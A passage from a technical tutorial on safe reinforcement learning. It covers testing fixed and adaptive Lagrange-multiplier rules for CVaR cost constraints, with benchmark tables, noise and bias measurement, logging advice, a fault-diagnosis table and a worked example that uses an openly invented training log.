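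They also compared an adaptive multiplier with a fixed one on the Ant task. The adaptive run had a training return of 2,715 at 688,000 steps but finished at −628, with a CVaR of 6.1. Three runs with a fixed λ averaged a return of 2,656 and a CVaR of 0.9. The adaptive run's collapse in return, with a CVaR far below the limit, would be consistent with λ overshooting, but a single run without a record of λ is not enough to establish that.

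### A benchmark of fixed and adaptive multipliers

The most thorough comparison of multiplier updates concerns mean cost. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) extends the fixed-multiplier experiments discussed earlier and plots reward against cost for 25 fixed values of λ. The upper edge of these points is an estimate of the Pareto frontier, the set of policies for which no other policy has both more reward and less cost.

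The slope of the frontier is the extra reward available from permitting one more unit of cost. On a task where a point robot circles an area, the frontier was steep below a cost of about 20 and nearly flat above it. On a button-pressing task, its slope was roughly constant. The same cost limit can therefore be severe on one task and have little effect on another.

For this reason, Spoor and colleagues tested each update at cost limits of 10 and 25 on four navigation tasks, and at 25 and 400 on four tasks with a speed limit. For each method, the table counts the tasks on which its average final cost over ten seeds was within the cost limit, and the tasks on which it had the best result among the methods that met the limit.

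| Method | Within tighter limit | Best at tighter limit | Within looser limit | Best at looser limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed λ chosen from the sweep | 6 of 8 | 1 | 3 of 8 | 1 |
| Standard update | 7 of 8 | 5 | 5 of 8 | 2 |
| PID update | 3 of 8 | 2 | 6 of 8 | 4 |

At the looser limits, no method complied on the goal-reaching task. The ranking reversed between limits, so testing at only one of them would have been misleading about which method was better. Some of these results depend on tiny margins. For example, the standard update failed on the goal-reaching task with a cost of 25.5 against a limit of 25.

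The PID result is weaker than it looks. The standard update had a step size of 0.035, while the PID rule had K_P = K_I = 0.0001 and K_D = 0. Taken at face value, the PID rule's integral gain was 350 times smaller. On the goal-reaching task with a limit of 10, the PID runs ended at a cost of 27.5. At that excess of 17.5, the integral term grows by only 0.0018 per iteration, or 3.1 over the run's 1,750 iterations, and the proportional term adds 0.0018 to λ. Those runs may still have been raising λ when training stopped. The experiment in effect compared two step sizes of the integral update, and Spoor and colleagues name the single PID setting as a limitation.

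Fixed multipliers had a different weakness, in that individual runs could end far from the limit. On HalfCheetah with a limit of 400, the multiplier chosen from the sweep gave a cost of 284 with a standard deviation of 428 across seeds, compared with 387 ± 62 for PID. A sweep is a good way to learn what a task permits, but feedback can bring individual runs closer to a chosen limit.

### Measuring noise and bias with a frozen policy

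A test of a CVaR multiplier rule should first measure the noise in its signal, the CVaR estimate used to update the multiplier. The tester should save the policy at three or four points in training. At each point, the tester freezes the policy and the threshold η, runs M further batches of N episodes with the same random exploration as in training, and applies the training code's own CVaR estimator to each batch. The standard deviation of the M estimates is the signal noise s.

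The bias can be estimated by subtracting the CVaR of all MN pooled episodes from the average of the M batch estimates. Both figures should come from the same episodes, so that most of their sampling error cancels. With exponential costs, ε = 0.1, N = 50 and M = 40, the average of the batch estimates has a standard error of 0.95, about as large as the bias of −0.9, but the difference has a standard error of only about 0.2. If the pooled CVaR came from a separate set of 2,000 episodes, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.3, too large to detect the bias reliably.

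Forty batches determine s to within about 11% if the errors are normal, and less precisely if they are skewed. Collecting them takes two million steps when episodes last 1,000 steps, so measuring s at a few checkpoints has to be enough. The method in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* already collects new data from a frozen policy before each multiplier update, so its code could use the same data to measure the noise.

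If the training algorithm learns η, the batch estimates should use the value η had at that checkpoint, so that the measured bias includes the effect of any lag in the threshold. The test should also record the share of episodes whose cost exceeds η, because a share far from ε shows the lag directly.

### What to record during training

For each update, the log should contain:

- λ and η;
- the constraint signal, before and after any clipping or averaging;
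- the number of complete episodes and the number above η;
- the mean cost and the reward.

The ratio of CVaR to mean cost is a warning sign that is easy to compute. It cannot exceed 1/ε when costs are non-negative, and a ratio close to that maximum means nearly all the cost comes from the tail episodes. On the task PointPush1, one method tested by Tetteh and Fleming had a mean cost of 20 and a CVaR of 204 for the worst 10%. A batch without any of those episodes would have had almost no cost.

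Correlations between logged signals can also distinguish real movement of the CVaR from measurement noise. In the linear model of CPPO's loop, errors in successive estimates are independent but the true CVaR changes slowly, so the correlation between neighbouring signals comes almost entirely from the true CVaR. For h = 0.1 and s = 6.0, this correlation is 0.03 at bK_I = 0.005 and 0.33 at bK_I = 0.05. At the larger value, the loop oscillates with a period of 28 iterations, and signals half a period apart have a correlation of −0.23. Two hundred iterations without a trend are enough for the correlations to distinguish the two settings, although their curves look similar. A signal averaged over several batches has correlated errors, so this test needs the raw estimates.

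OmniSafe's *Case Study* measures oscillation by the largest violation and by how often costs stay below the limit. Both measures are worth reporting, but it also drops points more than three standard deviations from the mean, which is unsuitable for a tail constraint. If episode costs were exponentially distributed with mean 10, such a filter would remove every episode with a cost above 40 and lower the CVaR of the worst 10% from 33.0 to 28.0.

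### Sweeping fixed multipliers

Before comparing update rules, it helps to train policies with several fixed values of λ and measure each policy's CVaR and reward on new episodes. The sweep shows whether any λ meets the limit and roughly where λ* lies. The slope of CVaR against λ is −b/h, which is needed to choose K_I. A flat curve, as on IcyLake, means that the policy update needs attention first.

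The full benchmark took 2,480 runs at about 23 processor core-hours each. A sweep for one task can be far smaller. Six values of λ spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, with three seeds each, take 18 runs, or about 410 core-hours at that rate. The largest λ should be high enough to push CVaR clearly below the limit. Otherwise, it will be unclear whether the limit is unattainable or the penalty is too small.

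Some limits may have no matching fixed λ. Training with a fixed λ maximises reward minus λ times cost, so it skips any part of the frontier of reward against cost that lies below the straight line joining two other points. Spoor and colleagues found that the Hopper robot's frontier was steep below a cost of 25, flatter up to about 300, and steep again beyond that. In such a region, a small change in λ can move the policy from one end to the other. A multiplier loop may then swing between two policies at any gain, and reducing K_I only slows the swings.

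The test's cost limits should come from the CVaR frontier. Spoor and colleagues recommend testing in both a steep and a flat region, for example at mean costs of 15 and 40 on PointGoal1. Those values can't be reused as CVaR limits because CVaR can be several times higher than the mean.

It also helps to choose a task where the route with the lower mean cost has the worse tail. In the April version of IcyLake, a snow tile always cost 2, while an ice tile cost 0.5 and had a 10% chance of causing a slip, which added 10. Ice had the lower mean cost, at 1.5 per tile. But over six ice tiles, 11% of episodes had two or more slips and a total cost of at least 23, while six snow tiles always cost 12. With a limit of 15, a rule that responds only to mean cost would lead the policy to the wrong route.

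### Comparing rules fairly

The comparison should use the same CVaR estimator, number of episodes per estimate, policy algorithm and order of updates for every rule. Otherwise a better estimator can make a poor rule look good. Every rule should also get the same number of settings and seeds, for example 12 settings with three seeds each.

The best setting then needs to be rerun on new seeds, because the best of 12 noisy scores tends to overstate how good its setting is. If all 12 settings were equally good and their errors were normal, the best score would still be expected to be 1.6 standard errors better than average. Tangri and Calliess reran their leading CPPO settings with 30 seeds before choosing between them. Running the chosen setting again on unused seeds would remove the bias left by that final choice.

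Another baseline is the standard multiplier update on mean cost, with the limit set below the CVaR limit. For a CVaR limit of 25, Tetteh and Fleming trained Lagrangian agents with mean-cost limits of 25, 10 and 5. The lower limits produced policies with a CVaR of zero on HalfCheetah and Hopper for one algorithm, and on Hopper alone for PPO-Lagrangian. These were single runs, but the baseline is attractive because the mean-cost signal is much less noisy than the CVaR signal. A CVaR rule is worth the extra noise only if it achieves higher reward at the same tail cost.

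Papers do not always report the quantity their method constrains. Tetteh and Fleming point out that *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* updates λ from CVaR but reports mean episode costs in its benchmark tables. A fair comparison needs CVaR, reward and total violation during training, for every seed.

### How many fresh episodes the final test needs

Training episodes are a poor final test because the loop has been pushing their estimated CVaR towards d. The final test should use new episodes and the policy as it will be deployed. Tetteh and Fleming ran 100 episodes per policy without exploration noise, averaged the ten most costly, and called a method safe only if every seed was within the limit.

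With exponential costs, a CVaR estimate from 100 episodes has a standard error of about 4.3. If the true CVaR is 33 and the limit is 30, a single unsafe policy passes roughly 27% of the time, but three independent ones all pass only 2% of the time. Requiring all three to pass also makes safe policies more likely to fail. With a limit of 36, three policies with a CVaR of 33 all pass in only about half of the tests.

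The calculation assumes independent episodes for each seed. Tetteh and Fleming reused the same 100 starting conditions for every policy, which makes comparisons between policies more precise. But if those conditions happen to be easy, every policy looks better than it is, and averaging over seeds does not remove the error.

A stricter test accepts a policy only if its estimate is at least 1.645 standard errors below the limit. A policy exactly on the limit then passes about 5% of the time. For a policy whose true CVaR is g below the limit to pass 80% of the time, the number of test episodes must be about

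$$N_{\text{test}} \approx 6.2\,N\left(\frac{s}{g}\right)^2,$$

where s is the noise measured with batches of N episodes. This is slightly too low when a batch's tail contains only one or two episodes. Using the large-sample variance for exponential costs, a gap of 3 requires about 1,300 episodes for the worst 10% and 6,800 for the worst 2%. Reducing the gap to 1 multiplies both numbers by nine.

This formula assumes that the variance of the costs is finite and that the measured s reflects the rare extremes. A test without such assumptions is impractical. Even with 1,300 episodes, the assumption-free upper bound described earlier must allow for 3.4% of episodes having the maximum cost of 1,000, which alone adds 339 to the CVaR of the worst 10%.

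The number of seeds also matters. If three out of three training runs are safe, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the method succeeds in at least 37% of runs. With thirty out of thirty, this figure rises to 90%. Jitter also makes the last policy partly a matter of chance, so testing several late checkpoints from each run gives a more reliable assessment of the rule.

### Telling the faults apart

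Oscillation, jitter, bias and collapse can all leave the true CVaR above its limit, but their symptoms differ. The table also includes the failure seen on IcyLake, in which the policy does not respond to λ.

| Fault | Signs in the log | Check | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillation | Cost and λ swing with a regular period; λ peaks about a quarter of a cycle after the cost | Signals half a period apart have a negative correlation | Lower K_I; add a small K_P if the response becomes too slow |
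| Jitter | λ moves irregularly, with no steady period | With the policy frozen, λ still moves just as irregularly | Pool more episodes; lower K_P and K_D, then K_I |
| Bias | λ is steady and positive, and the signal averages zero | Fresh episodes show that CVaR differs from d | Pool batches before sorting, or shift d by the measured bias |
| Collapse | λ is near zero, most signals are negative, and few episodes exceed η | The frozen policy violates the limit, and a larger fixed λ lowers its CVaR | Remove clipping and resets; pool enough batches to include tail events |
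| No response | λ is high or at its upper bound, and the signal stays positive | CVaR hardly changes across the fixed-λ sweep | Change the policy update or reconsider the limit |

A λ of zero is correct when CVaR estimated from fresh episodes is safely below d, because the constraint is then inactive.

### A worked example with an invented log

The following invented log shows eight consecutive updates of a CPPO-style algorithm with ε = 0.1, N = 50, d = 30 and K_I = 0.01. On average, a batch should have five episodes above η.

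| Update | λ before | η | Episodes above η | CVaR estimate | Signal | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 301 | 0.60 | 12.0 | 2 | 14 | −16 | 0.44 |
| 302 | 0.44 | 12.0 | 1 | 13 | −17 | 0.27 |
| 303 | 0.27 | 12.0 | 3 | 16 | −14 | 0.13 |
| 304 | 0.13 | 12.0 | 0 | 12 | −18 | 0.00 |
| 305 | 0.00 | 12.0 | 2 | 15 | −15 | 0.00 |
| 306 | 0.00 | 12.0 | 3 | 94 | +64 | 0.20 |
| 307 | 0.20 | 12.0 | 1 | 13 | −17 | 0.03 |
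| 308 | 0.03 | 12.0 | 2 | 14 | −16 | 0.00 |

Two details cast doubt on the policy's apparent safety, even though seven of the eight estimates are far below 30 and the overall average is 24. First, there are never more than three episodes above η, so the threshold is too high, and it hardly moves because CPPO multiplies its step by λ. Second, a signal of +64 in update 306 should have raised λ by 0.64, but λ rose by only 0.20, so the code must be clipping the signal at 20.

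The next step is to freeze the policy and run 40 more batches. Suppose that 16 of these 2,000 episodes cost about 412 each and that the other 184 episodes in the worst 10% average 13. The CVaR is then

$$\frac{16\times 412 + 184\times 13}{200} = 44.9,$$

with a standard error of about 8, nearly all of it from the small number of very costly episodes. The policy probably violates its limit by a wide margin.

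At this rate, 67% of batches contain no very costly episode and give a signal of about −16. The other 33% give +64 or more, which clipping reduces to +20. The average signal is +15.9 without clipping and −4.2 with it, so λ drifts towards zero when it should rise. Suppose a sweep with λ fixed at 0, 1, 2 and 4 gives CVaRs of 45, 36, 29 and 24. The policy responds to λ and can meet the limit at λ ≈ 1.9, so the fault is collapse, and the first remedy is to remove the clipping.

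The sweep also shows that K_I is too large for such a noisy signal. Near the limit, CVaR falls by about 7 per unit of λ, so b/h = 7 and the correction time at K_I = 0.01 is 14 iterations. If the very costly episodes become just rare enough to meet the limit, s is about 37, and the formula gives a jitter of 6.9. Lowering K_I to 0.002 reduces the jitter to 3.1. Starting the new run at λ = 1.9 avoids a long wait for the smaller step size to build up the penalty.

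Suppose the new run produces a policy with a true CVaR of 25 because only 0.3% of its episodes are now very costly. The noise is then 31 per batch, and the formula for the final test gives a length of about 12,000 episodes. A test of 100 episodes would be too short, because 45% of such tests on the original, collapsed policy would include none of its very costly episodes, and the policy would pass as safe.
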